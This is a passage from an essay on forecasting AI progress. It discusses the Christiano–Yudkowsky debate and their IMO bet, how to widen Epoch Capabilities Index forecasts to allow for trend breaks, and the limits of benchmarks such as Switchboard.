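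Reasoning models were a good test of Christiano's view because the field was already crowded and well funded. The jump was small, as he would expect, but the slope then rose by somewhere between 30% and 130%. Progress can be continuous and still rise far above the old trend line, so a forecaster who accepts Christiano's argument has reason to expect few large jumps, but not a constant slope.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about where the next important method will come from. Christiano agreed in November 2021 that his view depends on powerful AI emerging from a mainstream line of research that already attracts heavy investment. Yudkowsky thinks it could as easily come from a neglected one, in which case the record of Go would be the better guide. The table can't settle this, since it includes breaks of both kinds.

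The one question Christiano and Yudkowsky found to bet on was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so by Christiano's scoring, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano.

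That is a modest update, and Christiano had explained beforehand that people could learn little about trends from the result, because the contest had almost no earlier trend to extend and few people had worked on proving theorems by computer. He had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

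AI Impacts takes a position close to Christiano's. Large discontinuities, jumps equal to a hundred or more years of progress at the previous rate, are very rare in other technologies. AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that they are more likely in AI, but it considers the question open. Changes in a trend's slope, however, are not rare in this small collection of cases.

### Widening a forecast

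A forecaster can still use these past cases to decide how much uncertainty to add to a trend. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the trend line at 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record-setting model. A year later the trend line reaches 183, and the interval will run from about 178 to 192 if it keeps widening at its recent pace.

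That interval covers scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope, but it depends on the same trend continuing. To allow for a break in the trend, the forecaster has to give it a probability. Language models have changed method twice in the nine years since the transformer, or roughly a one-in-five chance of a change each year. The forecaster could assume that every change alters the slope, that the slope is equally likely to double or halve, and that the change could come on any day of the year. The first assumption goes further than the record supports.

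A break halfway through the year would add seven points if the slope doubled and remove three and a half if it halved. Combining these possibilities with the ordinary scatter gives the following ranges for December 2027:

| Chance of a break during the year | 90% range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 178 to 192 | 14 points |
| 20% | 177 to 194 | 17 points |
| 50% | 176 to 196 | 20 points |

Even a 50% chance of a break widens the ranges by only six points, because a new slope has little time to take effect within a year. The effect is much larger over longer periods. If the slope doubled in June 2027, the index would be seven points above the old line that December and 35 points above it two years later. The trend is therefore a good guide for a one-year forecast, even for someone who expects a change of method, but over three years or more the chance of a break may matter more than everything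 else in the calculation.

Giving halving and doubling equal odds is cautious, because none of the nine changes of method clearly lowered the slope. Progress slowed when a measure approached its ceiling or when an existing method ran out of easy gains, as in Go between 2012 and 2015. The lower half of the range is better understood as the chance that reasoning training runs out of easy gains before another method replaces it.

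### Pace and ability

All of these estimates concern the pace of progress on a measure, not which abilities a new method will bring. For example, training on captions made models more flexible, but this barely showed in the ImageNet error rate. Similarly, we cannot tell from a forecast of 183 on Epoch AI's index which tasks a model with that score could do.

A trend can also continue after the measure has stopped reflecting what people care about. By 2017, programs had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, though this depended on which estimate of human error was used, and estimates ranged from about 4% to 5.9%. Two months after Microsoft's result, *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) argued that the technology still worked only for some people, most of the time. The test consisted of 40 telephone conversations between native English speakers, collected in 2000. Even with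 an accurate forecast of the error rate, people would have known very little about how well the programs recognized anyone else's speech.

Progress can also move to areas that the old measure doesn't cover. Hannun expected smaller gains in general accuracy in the 2020s than in the 2010s, but still predicted an exciting decade for speech technology. Someone who followed only the word error rate couldn't distinguish such a decade from a dull one, because the line would flatten in both.
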